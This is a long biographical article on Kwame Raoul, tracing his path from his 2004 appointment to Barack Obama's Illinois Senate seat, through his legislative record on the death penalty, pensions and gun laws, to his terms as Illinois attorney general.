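# Kwame Raoul: From Illinois State Senator to Illinois Attorney General

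## Who is Kwame Raoul, and how did he come to take Barack Obama's seat in the Illinois Senate?

Kwame Raoul is the attorney general of Illinois, the state's chief legal officer. A Democrat and a Chicago lawyer, he took office in January 2019 and won a third term in November 2026. His second term began on 9 January 2023, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Biography*, and runs until 11 January 2027, according to the dates in Ballotpedia's *Kwame Raoul*. For the fourteen years before 2019, he held the Illinois Senate seat that Barack Obama gave up after winning election to the United States Senate. Raoul first got the seat by appointment in November 2004, when a committee of eleven local Democrats chose him. Toni Preckwinkle, a Chicago alderman who had beaten him in two elections, held the most votes on the committee.

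The Illinois constitution makes the attorney general "the legal officer of the State" and leaves the details to statute. According to the Illinois Attorney General, the officeholder represents the people of Illinois before the state supreme court, sues on the state's behalf, defends state officers sued over their official acts, and writes legal opinions for the governor, other officers and the legislature. State's attorneys, the elected county prosecutors, handle most ordinary criminal trials, but the attorney general advises them and can help at a trial when the public interest requires it. Other laws add specific duties, such as enforcing the Consumer Fraud and Deceptive Practices Act. The Illinois Attorney General receives about 25,000 consumer complaints a year, most commonly about motor vehicles and home repair.

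Those laws come from the General Assembly, the state legislature. The *Constitution of the State of Illinois* provides for 59 senators and 118 representatives, with two House districts inside each Senate district. A bill needs 30 votes in the Senate and 60 in the House, a majority of all the members elected to each chamber, regardless of how many attend. The governor can then sign or veto it, and three-fifths of each chamber can override a veto.

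### Schooling and first legal jobs

Raoul was born in Chicago in 1964 to Haitian immigrants and grew up in Hyde Park, the South Side neighbourhood around the University of Chicago. *Kwame Raoul (1964- )* (Washington, 2020), an entry in the online reference BlackPast, gives the fullest account of his schooling. He attended the University of Chicago Laboratory Schools, the university's private day school, from 1977 to 1982. His talent for mathematics led him to study engineering at the Illinois Institute of Technology, but he soon transferred to DePaul University, also in Chicago, where he earned a political science degree in 1987. Vote Smart, a nonprofit that compiles politicians' records, lists him at DePaul from 1984, so he would have studied engineering for at most two years.

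Raoul earned his law degree in 1993 from Chicago-Kent College of Law. Chicago-Kent is the law school of the Illinois Institute of Technology, which he had left as an undergraduate, and IIT Magazine has profiled him as an alumnus. Every biography that lists his undergraduate college lists DePaul, starting with the notice of new senators in the Illinois Legislative Research Unit's *First Reading* (2004). None of them mentions Columbia University, where Obama earned a degree.

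Raoul's first three legal jobs are well documented, but their order is less clear. He was a prosecutor in the Cook County State's Attorney's office, a lawyer in private practice, and a staff attorney at the City Colleges of Chicago, the city's community college system. A longer biography from the Illinois Attorney General puts the prosecutor's job first and lists work at the trial and appellate levels in the criminal, civil and juvenile divisions. The National Association of Women Lawyers (NAWL) gives the same order and describes the private practice as a boutique firm that Raoul opened afterwards. But according to *Raoul, Kwame*, a biography on Encyclopedia.com, he opened a practice in 1993, the year he received his law degree, and became a prosecutor later. Washington puts the prosecutor's job first but also dates the practice to 1993. If Washington is right, Raoul was a prosecutor for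 only months before opening his practice, which seems short for work in three divisions and at two levels of court. The official order is probably correct and the 1993 date a little early, though the two jobs might also have overlapped.

The practice covered a range of matters, and Raoul often represented clients too poor to pay. At City Colleges he worked mainly on labour and employment law, including a three-week strike by full-time faculty that was still recent when the Senate seat came open. Accounts differ on how large a part he played in ending the strike. The Encyclopedia.com biography credits him with negotiating the settlement, while the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, reported in November 2004 that he had "helped to resolve" the walkout.

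### Two defeats in the 4th Ward

Chicago elects one alderman from each of its fifty wards to the city council. The 4th Ward included part of Hyde Park and Kenwood, which were racially mixed, liberal and fairly prosperous, and a much poorer north end. Preckwinkle had held the seat since 1991. Raoul challenged her in 1995 and came second of four, with 2,259 votes (21.2%) to her 6,027 (56.6%). He ran again in 1999, when about a thousand more people voted, and came last of three, with 2,082 votes (17.8%) to her 7,069 (60.5%). Preckwinkle won more than half the vote both times, so there was no runoff.

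Some biographies add a third defeat, but it is doubtful. According to Encyclopedia.com, Raoul ran in 1996 for the state Senate seat in the 12th District, won the endorsement of the city's daily newspapers and lost to an incumbent. Washington repeats the story, but apparently from the same biography, a copy of which is among the entry's listed sources, so the two accounts amount to one source. The Chicago Maroon, writing eight years after the supposed race, mentioned only a campaign against Preckwinkle, which it dated to 1996. The district number could also be a mistake, since at least one report of the 2004 appointment wrongly called Obama's seat the 12th. A muddled memory of the 1995 ward race would explain most of this. The newspaper endorsements would be an oddly specific detail to invent, but they could belong to one of the aldermanic campaigns. Without an election return to confirm it,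 the 1996 bid is best left out of the count.

### The vacancy of November 2004

Raoul began preparing for the seat about a year before it became vacant. By late 2003 Obama was running for the United States Senate, and a win would open the 13th District, which stretched along the lakefront from near downtown through Hyde Park to South Shore. Raoul's father, a physician who had treated low-income patients on the South Side for nearly thirty years, had long thought his son was wasting his time in politics. He changed his mind when he was terminally ill, and organised friends and a network of Haitian doctors to contribute. Raoul raised some $60,000 between August and November 2004, according to the Encyclopedia.com biography. *Obama Replacement Named*, a report by vouchey (2004) for the news site Chicagoist, gives a figure of $52,000, with a target of $200,000 before the 2006 election.

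Obama won on 2 November and resigned from the state Senate two days later, effective immediately. The Illinois Senate's official record, the *Senate Journal* (2004), contains his resignation letter and the papers that made Raoul a senator.

When an Illinois state legislator resigns, the legislator's party fills the seat without a special election. A committee of the party's local officials, called committeemen, whose areas fall inside the district chooses the successor. Under the statute as it stood in January 2025, reproduced in FindLaw's *General Assembly vacancies*, the committee has 30 days to act. In Chicago, each member casts as many votes as the departing legislator won in that member's part of the district at the last election for the seat, and the winner needs a majority of the departing legislator's total. The 2004 committee used the same method, and because Obama had received 48,669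 votes in November 2002, his successor needed 24,335.

Under the Illinois constitution, a state Senate appointee serves only until the next general election if more than 28 months of the term remain. Obama's term had about 26 months left, so whoever the committee picked would hold the seat until the 2006 election.

The certificate of appointment gives every member's weight, and the signatures show who backed the choice:

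| Committee member | Votes | Share of total | Signed the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preckwinkle | 13,920 | 28.6% | Yes |
| Hairston (chair) | 12,922 | 26.6% | Yes |
| Natarus | 6,559 | 13.5% | Yes |
| Beavers | 5,304 | 10.9% | Yes |
| Rush | 2,828 | 5.8% | Yes |
| Troutman | 2,597 | 5.3% | No |
| Tillman | 2,310 | 4.7% | No |
| Pope | 1,611 | 3.3% | Yes |
| Stroger | 311 | 0.6% | By proxy |
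| Roth | 307 | 0.6% | By proxy |
| Lyle | 0 | 0% | Yes |

Preckwinkle and Leslie Hairston, the alderman of the neighbouring 5th Ward, together held 26,842 votes, about 55%, so they could outvote the other nine members if they agreed. According to vouchey, they had announced the previous summer that they would vote together.

That left little room for the favourite, Will Burns, a 31-year-old senior adviser to Emil Jones, the president of the state Senate. Burns had earlier worked in Obama's district office. He claimed Jones's backing, and the *Chicago Tribune* wrote that those ties gave him an advantage. The number of applicants is uncertain. The Tribune reported at least eight names on the morning of the vote, and the Chicago Maroon later counted seven candidates; one may have dropped out in between. Hairston told the Maroon that Obama had neither consulted the committee nor made a recommendation.

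The committee met on Saturday 6 November and chose Raoul with 43,762 votes, nearly 90% of the total. According to the Encyclopedia.com biography, all but one member supported him. The certificate suggests that two members either withheld their support or were absent. The lines for Tillman and Troutman are unsigned, and their combined 4,907 votes equal the difference between Raoul's tally and the full 48,669.

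Miller (2004), in *Obama's replacement named*, a post on the Illinois political newsletter Capitol Fax, called the result surprising because Raoul had run against Preckwinkle. Preckwinkle said in a statement, "We were trying to find the most electable candidate", as well as the one who would best represent the district. Hairston praised his service to the city and his "ward-organization work", which included volunteer legal clinics. Miller also heard that a history of working with the community had won Raoul the seat.

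Electability was a reasonable concern, with an election two years away and a disappointed rival who had the Senate president's support. Raoul's earlier campaigns may have helped him here. The Maroon noted that he was the only applicant who had ever run for office, and suggested that this might have decided the choice. Both races had also put his name on the ballot in Preckwinkle's ward, which belonged to the heaviest voting bloc in the district. It is unclear from the public statements how Raoul and Preckwinkle went from opponents in 1999 to allies in 2004. It is also unclear whether Preckwinkle persuaded Hairston to support Raoul or Hairston persuaded Preckwinkle, since the joint vote would have been the same either way.

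Raoul's Senate service began the same day, 6 November 2004, when he took the oath before Justice Charles E. Freeman of the Illinois Supreme Court. The papers reached the Secretary of State on Monday 8 November, and the Senate's secretary read the notice aloud that afternoon with Jones in the chair. The Illinois Senate's *Senate Transcript* (2004) records the exchange that followed. Jones, whose candidate had just lost, invited the new senator to speak and said Raoul was sure to be very brief. Raoul thanked everyone in three sentences and promised to get to work that day, and Jones replied, "You pass more bills when you're brief."

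The Maroon reported that Burns had vowed to run against Raoul in 2006, but Burns told the Tribune only that there would be an election, "and we'll see what happens then." Raoul had no opponent in the 2006 Democratic primary. Jones also came to support Raoul. When Obama's U.S. Senate seat fell vacant after the 2008 presidential election, the Lincoln Daily News (2008) reported that Jones had called Raoul a worthy successor for that seat too.

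### Practising law as a senator

Illinois legislators can hold other jobs, so Raoul could practice law privately throughout his years in the Senate. The state constitution restricts only their pay from other public bodies for time they spend attending the General Assembly. In April 2010, the Detroit-based law firm Miller Canfield (2010) announced that he had joined its Chicago office as senior counsel and would remain a senator. He was still there in December 2011, by then with the title "of counsel", according to the firm's *Kwame Raoul Receives Award for Contributions to Improving Criminal Justice* (2011).

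In 2012 he became a partner in the Chicago office of Quarles & Brady, a Milwaukee-based firm. Kinney Recruiting's *Kwame Raoul Joins Quarles & Brady*, which reproduces the announcement, places him in the labor and employment group. IIT Magazine reported an understanding that he would still spend much of his time on public service, as he had at Miller Canfield. Raoul had been leaning towards a private-sector career until his teenage son told him he had come to appreciate his father's work. At seven, the son had hoped Raoul would lose the 2006 election and stay home more. Vote Smart dates the partnership from 2012 to 2019, so it overlapped with his last six or seven years in the Senate.

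The official biographies describe Raoul as a partner at two national firms. One is clearly Quarles & Brady. Miller Canfield is the obvious candidate for the other, but its notices list him as senior counsel and then of counsel, and neither title normally means partner. The longer official biography mentions a health care practice group as well as labour and employment, which may refer to work at another firm, perhaps between 2004 and 2010. It is equally possible that the biographies use "partner" loosely for his job at Miller Canfield.

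## What did Raoul do in fourteen years as a state senator?

Raoul was appointed to the Senate in 2004 and never faced a close race for his seat. He won 89.6% of the vote against Republican Charles Kinzer in November 2006, and ran unopposed in the primary and general elections of 2010, 2012 and 2016. Because his seat was safe, he could take on issues that might lose other legislators their seats, including the death penalty and public pensions.

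Raoul also chaired the Senate's Redistricting Committee and its Pensions and Investments Committee in 2011–2013, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Kwame Raoul (D)*. He later chaired Judiciary and was vice chair of Criminal Law, according to State AG Report's *Spotlight*, which credits him with laws that expanded early voting, helped poor households with energy bills and cracked down on payday lenders. The Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority also credits him with two laws for survivors of domestic violence and sexual assault, the Safe Homes Act and the Sexual Assault Survivors' Bill of Rights.

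Several of his best-known laws are hard to find by title because Illinois legislators often replace the whole text of a pending bill, while the official record keeps the old title. The record lists the bill that ended the death penalty as a measure on probation officers' qualifications, and the one on gun background checks as a measure on registration fees for sex offenders.

### Abolishing the death penalty

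Illinois had stopped executing people well before Raoul's bill. Governor George Ryan imposed a moratorium in 2000, after more than a dozen people on death row were exonerated, and in 2003 he commuted 167 death sentences to life in prison. But courts could still sentence people to death, and capital cases remained expensive. According to the Death Penalty Information Center (2011), the state had spent over $100 million on these cases through one fund since 2003.

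Raoul was chief sponsor of Senate Bill 3539, which abolished the death penalty, and Representative Karen Yarbrough handled it in the House. In January 2011 it fell one vote short in the House. Yarbrough pulled the bill and called a second vote the same day, and it passed 60–54, with exactly the votes it needed. The Senate passed it 32–25 on 11 January, the day before the legislative term ended and all unfinished bills died.

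Opponents in the Senate argued that reforms since the moratorium had fixed the system. Raoul answered with the cases of Jerry Hobbs and Kevin Fox, two innocent men who, as the ACLU recounted, were detained for long periods on charges of murdering their own children. Senator William Haine, a former county prosecutor, wanted to keep the penalty. According to the Chicago Tribune's *Illinois death penalty ban sent to Gov. Pat Quinn* (2011), he said that demanding perfection meant "speculation about a future faulty case", whereas the state's fifteen condemned murderers were not speculation. Senators Kirk Dillard and Linda Holmes wanted a referendum. WBEZ's *Bill abolishing death penalty passes legislature* reported Raoul's reply that in a representative democracy, legislators were responsible for the decision.

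Governor Pat Quinn supported the death penalty and would not say beforehand whether he would sign the bill to abolish it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Death penalty bill heads to governor*. He signed it on 9 March 2011. Five years later, Raoul said that new revelations about innocent people on death row had motivated him, in a statement in the Citizen Newspaper Group's *Sen. Raoul Reflects on Five Years Since Abolition of Death Penalty*. Raoul also sponsored a 2009 law that created a commission to examine claims of police torture.

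### District maps and workers' compensation

Raoul was also chief sponsor of the Illinois Voting Rights Act, Senate Bill 3976, which Quinn signed two days before the abolition bill. It protects racial and language minorities when the legislature redraws its own districts after each census. Mapmakers must try to create districts where a minority group can elect its preferred candidate with the help of other voters, or at least influence the result. Raoul had tried for a bigger change in 2010 with a constitutional amendment on redistricting. The House voted 69–47 for it, two votes short of the three-fifths it needed.

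The new act, in which Raoul had written protections for minority voters, soon applied to his own work. As chairman of the Redistricting Committee, he was chief sponsor of three bills that became law in June 2011, with new maps that the legislature drew for itself. The Senate adopted his accompanying resolution 35–22.

Raoul was the Senate sponsor of House Bill 1698, which overhauled workers' compensation, the system that pays for injuries at work. John Bradley was its chief sponsor in the House, and Quinn signed it on 28 June 2011. Among other changes, the law cut the maximum fees for treating injured workers by 30%. The Illinois Attorney General's biography of Raoul lists it among his achievements. But two years after the signing, Dan Duffy, a Republican senator and small business owner who had opposed the law from the start, said it "went absolutely nowhere". He cited it as a reason to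 distrust the business groups that were supporting Raoul's next big compromise.

### The 2013 pension law

That compromise was a plan to cut the pensions of state workers and teachers. In 2013 the state's five retirement funds were $97.4 billion short of what they owed and held 41% of the money they needed. Raoul, who had served on a pension task force in 2009, told the Senate that the main cause was the state's failure to pay its share. Legislative analysts attributed about 47% of the growth in the shortfall since 1985 to underpayment and 9.3% to benefit increases.

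The state constitution made pension cuts difficult. It calls membership of a public pension system "an enforceable contractual relationship" and forbids the state to diminish or impair the benefits. The Senate president, John Cullerton, tried to get around this by letting workers choose between smaller annual pension increases and the loss of subsidised health care in retirement. The unions backed his plan, and many lawyers and politicians thought a change was legal only if workers agreed to it. The plan passed the Senate but not the House, where Speaker Michael Madigan wanted to cut benefits without offering a choice. On 30 May 2013 the Senate rejected the House's version of Senate Bill 1 by 42 votes to 16, and Raoul voted no.

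In June the two chambers formed a conference committee to write a version both could accept. Raoul chaired the ten-member bipartisan committee. According to the Daily Herald's *How Illinois' pension deal got done*, his main concession was to begin negotiating without Cullerton's choice in mind, which opened the way to a deal with Madigan and the Republicans. The committee worked through the summer and autumn, but the legislative leaders settled the final terms in late November.

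Most of the projected savings depended on smaller annual pension increases. Retirees had been getting 3% a year, compounded. Under the new formula, the 3% would apply only to the first $1,000 of pension for each year of service, or $800 for workers who also had Social Security. These thresholds would rise with inflation. A retiree outside Social Security with 30 years of service and a $50,000 pension would get an increase of $900 instead of $1,500. Current workers would also miss one to five annual increases, depending on their age, and those aged 45 or younger would retire up to five years later.

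In return, workers would contribute 1% less of their pay. The state promised to fund the systems fully by 2044, and the pension funds could sue if it missed a payment. But Raoul acknowledged that the legislature could still change the payment schedule by passing another law. He put the total savings at $160 billion by 2045.

The 327-page plan passed the committee and both chambers all on 3 December. Duffy complained that senators had received the full text only the day before and that most savings would not arrive until the 2040s. The Illinois Policy Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed the bill because it thought the cuts were too small. In *Pension-slashing bill passes Senate, House*, the public employees' union AFSCME Council 31 accused legislators of "stealing the retirement savings of public servants" and threatened to sue.

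During the debate, Raoul was questioned by Toi Hutchinson, a Democratic senator who was studying law and expected the bill to end up in court. According to the Illinois Senate's transcript, Raoul agreed that the bill would directly reduce the benefits of current workers and retirees, and that other feasible options existed. Hutchinson asked whether the state was sacrificing people's pensions to protect its finances. Raoul called that a harsh description, but added, "I suppose yes." He could not say whether the bill was the least restrictive way to solve the problem, but said it was what the political climate allowed. In his closing speech he said that if he controlled thirty votes, "this would not be the bill that I presented", and that he had publicly favoured a different constitutional approach.

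The bill got exactly the 30 votes it needed in the Senate, with 24 against and three voting present. Linda Holmes, a Democrat on Raoul's own committee, voted no. The House passed it 62–53, and Quinn signed it two days later. Even some supporters doubted it was constitutional, according to Dunn on the Illinois Issues blog, and Cullerton said it was time to let the courts decide.

On 8 May 2015 all seven justices of the state supreme court ruled against the law. They included Charles Freeman, who had sworn Raoul in as a senator. Attorney General Lisa Madigan's office had argued that the state kept emergency powers to override the pension clause in a crisis. Raoul's answers to Hutchinson had not helped this argument, since a state with other options has a weaker claim to an emergency. The justices noted in the Illinois Supreme Court's *In re Pension Reform Litigation* (2015) that employees had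 always paid their full share and that the constitution's drafters had adopted the clause because the state kept underfunding pensions. The Illinois State Bar Association's *In re Pension Reform Litigation* (2015) explains that the rest of the law fell too because the cuts were its core purpose.

Raoul broke the deadlock between the chambers by giving up workers' choice, the feature that Cullerton had considered necessary to make the cuts legal. Cullerton's version might also have failed in court, but Raoul knew the legal risk when he asked for votes, and the compromise he helped build saved the state no money.

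### Gun sales and police conduct

Raoul had more lasting success with two other laws from these years. In August 2013 Quinn signed House Bill 1189, which extended background checks to private gun transfers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 1189 98th General Assembly* lists Raoul as its chief sponsor in the Senate and Michael Zalewski as its chief sponsor in the House. Illinois already required gun owners to hold a state identification card, and private sellers had to keep a record of the buyer's card for ten years. The new law also made private sellers check with the State Police before a sale. After JB Pritzker became governor in 2019, the campaign group Moms Demand Action was still urging him to sign a bill to close "a critical gap" in the state's background checks.

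The 2015 policing law, Senate Bill 1304, followed a year of national protest over deaths at the hands of police. Raoul was its chief Senate sponsor and had worked on standards for body cameras since 2014. Elgie Sims, the chief House sponsor, described months of negotiation with both parties, police organisations and community groups. The House passed the bill 107–3, according to The Caucus Blog's *Body camera rules, other police reforms approved by Illinois House* (2015), and the Senate gave final approval on 30 May. Governor Bruce Rauner, a Republican, signed it in August.

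The law banned chokeholds, required independent investigators to examine every death involving an officer, and made their reports public. It also increased police training and required officers to report more about their stops and arrests. Its camera rules were the closest Raoul came to major legislation on surveillance technology. They set out when officers had to record and how long departments had to keep the footage, but let each department decide whether to use cameras. "This is not a mandate," Raoul told reporters, according to NBC Chicago. A later state law made the cameras compulsory.

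The ACLU of Illinois thought the camera rules struck the right balance between police oversight and personal privacy. The Community Renewal Society, a Chicago faith-based group, had asked for stricter rules, with recording of all encounters with civilians and clear consequences for officers who failed to record. In *Illinois General Assembly Approves Police Body-Worn Camera Guidelines*, the group called the law a first step.

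### Longer sentences for repeat gun offenders

Raoul's 2017 gun law was much more divisive, partly because it seemed to conflict with his earlier work on criminal justice. Another Chicago Democrat, Antonio Muñoz, first sponsored the bill, Senate Bill 1722, and an early version passed committee by only 6 votes to 5. Raoul took over as chief sponsor on 5 April. The next day he introduced a rewritten bill, and the Senate passed it 35–9, with four members voting present.

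Under the old law, a judge could sentence a felon caught with a gun to between three and 14 years in prison. For felons with certain earlier convictions, Raoul's bill raised the minimum to seven years. It set a range of six to seven years for a related offence, aggravated unlawful use of a weapon. Judges could go below these ranges if they explained why on the record. To balance the tougher gun sentences, the bill softened some drug penalties. For example, it halved the size of the zones around schools and other protected places where dealing brought a longer sentence.

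The House added a programme that let some first-time weapon offenders avoid a conviction, and limited the new sentencing ranges to five years. Representative Camille Lilly requested ten estimates of the bill's impact in one day, including its effect on pensions, and withdrew them all the next day, apparently to delay the bill. The bill passed the House 70–41, and Rauner signed it on 23 June, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of SB 1722 100th General Assembly*.

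Supporters argued that a small number of repeat offenders committed much of Chicago's gun violence. The city had more than 760 homicides in 2016, 91% of them with guns. Its police superintendent, Eddie Johnson, told a House committee that the law would cut shootings in half over time. Miller (2023), in *AG Raoul blasts lawmakers for allowing his criminal enhancement penalty law*, called that prediction "wildly incorrect".

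Critics saw longer sentences for possessing a gun as a burden with no proven benefit. A 2021 study by the state's Sentencing Policy Advisory Council found that the law lengthened the average sentence by about five months for aggravated unlawful use of a weapon and four months for possession by a felon. Sentences of at least six years for the first offense became about 3.2 times as likely, and sentences of at least seven years for the second became about 2.5 times as likely. These figures do not show whether the law prevented any shootings.

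The law expired at the end of 2023, a year later than the original limit. The Senate had voted 42–12 to extend it again, but Representative Will Guzzardi, a progressive Democrat who controlled the bill in the House, refused to move it forward. Raoul, by then attorney general, said it was "hogwash" to call the law a mandatory minimum because judges kept their discretion. He blamed himself for not lobbying legislators individually. Judges could depart from the ranges, as he said, and the modest rise in average sentences may mean that they often did. But they had to justify departing, and the ranges were still meant to lengthen sentences, which the study found they had done.

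### The United States Senate vacancy of 2008

After Obama won the presidency in November 2008, Governor Rod Blagojevich considered appointing Raoul, among others, to Obama's seat in the United States Senate, ten years before Raoul left the state Senate. Raoul withdrew, and said he had been wary of getting into a quid pro quo with the governor. Federal agents arrested Blagojevich that December on charges that included trying to sell the appointment. Withdrawing kept Raoul clear of the scandal, but his explanation appeared in the press only days after the arrest, so hindsight may have influenced it.

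## How did Raoul win the attorney general's office, and what has he done with it in Illinois?

In September 2017, Lisa Madigan, the attorney general since 2003, announced that she would not seek a fifth term. Raoul entered the race to succeed her within a week, although political observers had expected him to run for mayor of Chicago in 2019.

### The 2018 primary

Seven other Democrats ran. The best known was Pat Quinn, who as governor had signed Raoul's bills on the death penalty, pensions and background checks. Sharon Fairley had run Chicago's police oversight agency, Nancy Rotering was the mayor of Highland Park, and Scott Drury was a state representative. The other three, Jesse Ruiz, Renato Mariotti and Aaron Goldstein, were also lawyers.

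Most of the party establishment backed Raoul. The Cook County Democratic Party endorsed him, as did state Senate president John Cullerton, three members of Congress from the Chicago area and the AFL-CIO union federation. The Chicago Teachers Union and both statewide teachers' unions also endorsed him, although he had chaired the committee behind the 2013 pension cuts. The state supreme court had since struck down those cuts, which may have made them easier to forgive.

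Opponents attacked Raoul for taking campaign money from tobacco companies as a senator. Quinn faced criticism over his record as governor, particularly a mismanaged programme of anti-violence grants. Many voters decided late. In February, a Southern Illinois University poll had Raoul leading Quinn 22% to 18%, with 39% undecided. Two polls in March put Quinn ahead, by eight points and then by two.

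On 20 March Raoul won the primary with 390,472 votes (30.17%) to Quinn's 352,425 (27.23%). Fairley came third with 12.7%, and the six candidates behind Quinn shared nearly 43%. Illinois has no runoffs in party primaries, so Raoul's lead of 38,047 votes was enough for the nomination. Quinn was better known, but Raoul's endorsements, and the campaign workers that unions and party organisations can supply, may have decided such a close race.

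### Three general elections

Raoul's Republican opponent in 2018 was Erika Harold, a lawyer from Urbana and a former Miss America. Harold promised to pursue public corruption and argued that Illinois needed an attorney general independent of Michael Madigan, the House speaker and Lisa Madigan's father. Raoul emphasised abortion rights and resistance to the Trump administration. On his campaign website, which Ballotpedia reproduces, he promised to defend the state's abortion laws in court and reduce a backlog of complaints about access to public records and meetings. He also wanted the office to have the power to sue employers who underpaid workers, and cited his Senate record on guns, including tougher penalties for repeat offenders.

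In 2022 Raoul had no primary opponent. Thomas DeVore, a lawyer from downstate Illinois, won a three-way Republican primary with 44.2% of the vote. DeVore had become known for suing Governor Pritzker over pandemic restrictions, so he had already faced Raoul's office in court. He also opposed the state's plan to end cash bail. Raoul again campaigned on abortion, which had become more urgent that June when the U.S. Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

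The 2026 nominee, Bob Fioretti, was a former Chicago alderman. Like Raoul, he had lost two races to Toni Preckwinkle. Fioretti's were for president of the Cook County Board, as a Democrat in 2018 and as a Republican in 2022. In October 2026, *Statewide races* (Moore and Szalinski, 2026) described the Republican candidates for statewide office as little known and less well funded than the Democrats.

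| Year | Republican opponent | Votes for Raoul | Votes for opponent | Raoul's share of two-party vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Erika Harold | 2,488,326 (54.71%) | 1,944,142 (42.74%) | 56.1% |
| 2022 | Thomas DeVore | 2,219,420 (54.35%) | 1,774,468 (43.45%) | 55.6% |
| 2026 | Bob Fioretti | 2,624,436 (62.3%) | 1,585,859 (37.7%) | 62.3% |

Libertarian candidates took 2.55% of the vote in 2018 and 2.20% in 2022, but Raoul and Fioretti were the only candidates on the 2026 ballot. Raoul's share of the two-party vote is therefore a fairer comparison. It fell slightly in 2022 and then rose almost seven points in 2026. The lack of a Libertarian candidate explains little of that gain, since Raoul would have had only 56.5% in 2022 even with every Libertarian vote. The 2026 totals may differ slightly from the certified count, but small corrections would hardly affect a lead of more than a million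 votes.

Much of the gain probably came from a good year for Democrats nationwide. They won control of Congress and took five attorney general posts from Republicans (O'Brien, 2026, *Democrats swipe 5 attorney general posts. What's next?*). In Illinois they kept all six statewide executive offices (WTTW News, 2026, *Illinois Democrats Keep Control of Statewide Offices*).

Raoul did not stand out among the state's Democrats in early returns. *Election night results* (Miller, 2026) gives Associated Press figures with nearly 40% of votes counted. Raoul had 63.7% of the two-party vote, fifth among the six Democrats at the top of statewide tickets. Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias led with 66.8%. Margaret Croke, a state representative, had 63.6% in the race for comptroller, the only state executive office without an incumbent on the ballot. Most ballots were still uncounted, and the Democrats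 faced different Republican opponents. Still, if eight years in office had earned Raoul a large personal vote, he should have been further ahead of Croke.

### Workers, crime and victims

Raoul soon got the power over employers that he had promised to seek. As a senator he had sponsored a bill to create a workplace protection unit in the attorney general's office, but Governor Rauner vetoed it. Governor Pritzker signed a new version in 2019. According to the Illinois Attorney General, the law formalised the Worker Protection Unit and gave the office clear authority to enforce worker protection laws. The office can now sue employers that repeatedly break these laws, including the minimum wage law, which helps workers whose individual losses are too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

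Raoul also leads a task force of state officials and prosecutors on wage theft and the misclassification of employees as independent contractors, which companies use to avoid obligations to them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, his office responded to thousands of safety complaints from workers. His campaign biography credits him with securing millions of dollars in unpaid wages. Its main example is a $25 million settlement with the food delivery company Grubhub, but that was only partly a labour case because the alleged deception also harmed customers and restaurants.

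In 2021 Raoul created the state's first Organized Retail Crime Task Force, which works with police to investigate smash-and-grab thefts and the networks behind them. His campaign says the task force has recovered millions of dollars' worth of stolen goods. A 2022 law made organised retail crime a specific offence and let the attorney general take such cases to a statewide grand jury. That makes it easier to pursue theft rings that operate in several counties, because each county's prosecutor might see only part of the scheme.

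Raoul's office also built Crime Gun Connect, a database of gun traces for Illinois law enforcement agencies. Investigators trace a gun found at a crime scene from its manufacturer to the dealer and then to the first retail buyer. A trace may help with a single case, and combining many traces can reveal dealers or buyers whose guns are repeatedly linked to crimes. Tracing is less effective once a gun has passed between private owners, though the sale records required by Illinois law can help.

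The office helps run a programme that compensates victims of violent crime for costs such as medical bills and funerals. It also makes grants to public agencies and nonprofits that support victims and witnesses. In his first two years, according to his office, Raoul made applications more efficient, publicised the programme in communities affected by violence, and increased grant funding. The office's account gives no sums or numbers of people helped, so it is hard to judge how much these changes achieved. Raoul also leads the state's Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force, which investigates and prosecutes people who use technology to abuse children.

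### The investigation of Catholic clergy

Raoul's best-known investigation began under Lisa Madigan, who opened an inquiry into Illinois's six Catholic dioceses in August 2018, after a Pennsylvania grand jury published findings on sexual abuse by Catholic priests. Raoul continued the inquiry for more than four years and published the results in May 2023.

His investigators reviewed more than 100,000 pages of diocesan records and received more than 600 confidential communications, including letters, phone calls and interviews with survivors. They identified 451 clerics and religious brothers who had abused at least 1,997 children between 1950 and 2019. Before the inquiry, the dioceses had publicly named only 103 abusers. The dioceses added many names during the inquiry, partly because the investigators pressed them to. Some of the abusers not named at first belonged to religious orders, and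 some dioceses had left them off their lists because they answered to their orders and not to the local bishop.

The report described the abuse and decades of cover-ups, and recommended changes in how dioceses handle allegations and treat survivors. But it could not lead to many prosecutions. Many of the accused had died, and time limits barred charges and lawsuits over much of the older abuse. Many of the findings had not been tested in court. For most survivors, the result was public recognition of what had happened to them.

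Chicago's archbishop, Cardinal Blase Cupich, apologised to survivors. He denied that his archdiocese was still hiding abusers and said it had been reporting allegations to the civil authorities for years. His defence concerned recent practice, but most of the abuse in the report was decades old.

### Defending Illinois laws in court

Much of the attorney general's work begins when someone sues the state. The office defends Illinois laws regardless of who wrote them or whether the attorney general supported them, as it did with the 2013 pension law under Lisa Madigan. Since 2019, Raoul has had the same duty toward laws passed by the legislature in which he used to serve.

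One of these was the Pretrial Fairness Act, which ended cash bail as part of a large criminal justice law that Pritzker signed in 2021. Previously, a judge could require defendants to pay money to go home before trial, so some stayed in jail because they were poor. Now, defendants are normally released unless prosecutors ask for detention and persuade a judge that, for example, the defendant is a danger to others or likely to flee.

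Dozens of sheriffs and state's attorneys sued to stop the change. James Rowe, the Democratic state's attorney of Kankakee County, was the lead plaintiff in *Rowe v. Raoul*. A county judge ruled for the challengers in December 2022, days before the change was due to take effect, and the Illinois Supreme Court put the change on hold statewide.

The case depended on the meaning of a clause in the state constitution that makes most defendants "bailable by sufficient sureties". The challengers argued that this clause guaranteed money bail, so the legislature could not abolish it by an ordinary law. They also cited a clause that requires courts to consider victims' safety when setting the amount of bail, and said the law interfered with judges' authority. Raoul's office argued that a surety need not be money and that legislators had long regulated bail. In July 2023 the court upheld the law 5–2,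 and cash bail ended that September. The two dissenting justices thought the law violated the constitutional rights of crime victims.

The fight over the state's assault weapons ban has lasted longer. Pritzker signed the ban in January 2023, six months after a gunman killed seven people at an Independence Day parade in Highland Park. It prohibits the sale of many semi-automatic rifles and of magazines above a certain size, but people who already owned the rifles could keep them by registering them. DeVore, who had lost to Raoul two months earlier, quickly sued on behalf of hundreds of gun owners and won a temporary order protecting his clients. In a separate case that August, the state supreme court upheld the ban 4–3 against claims that its exemptions, such as those for police officers, treated people unequally.

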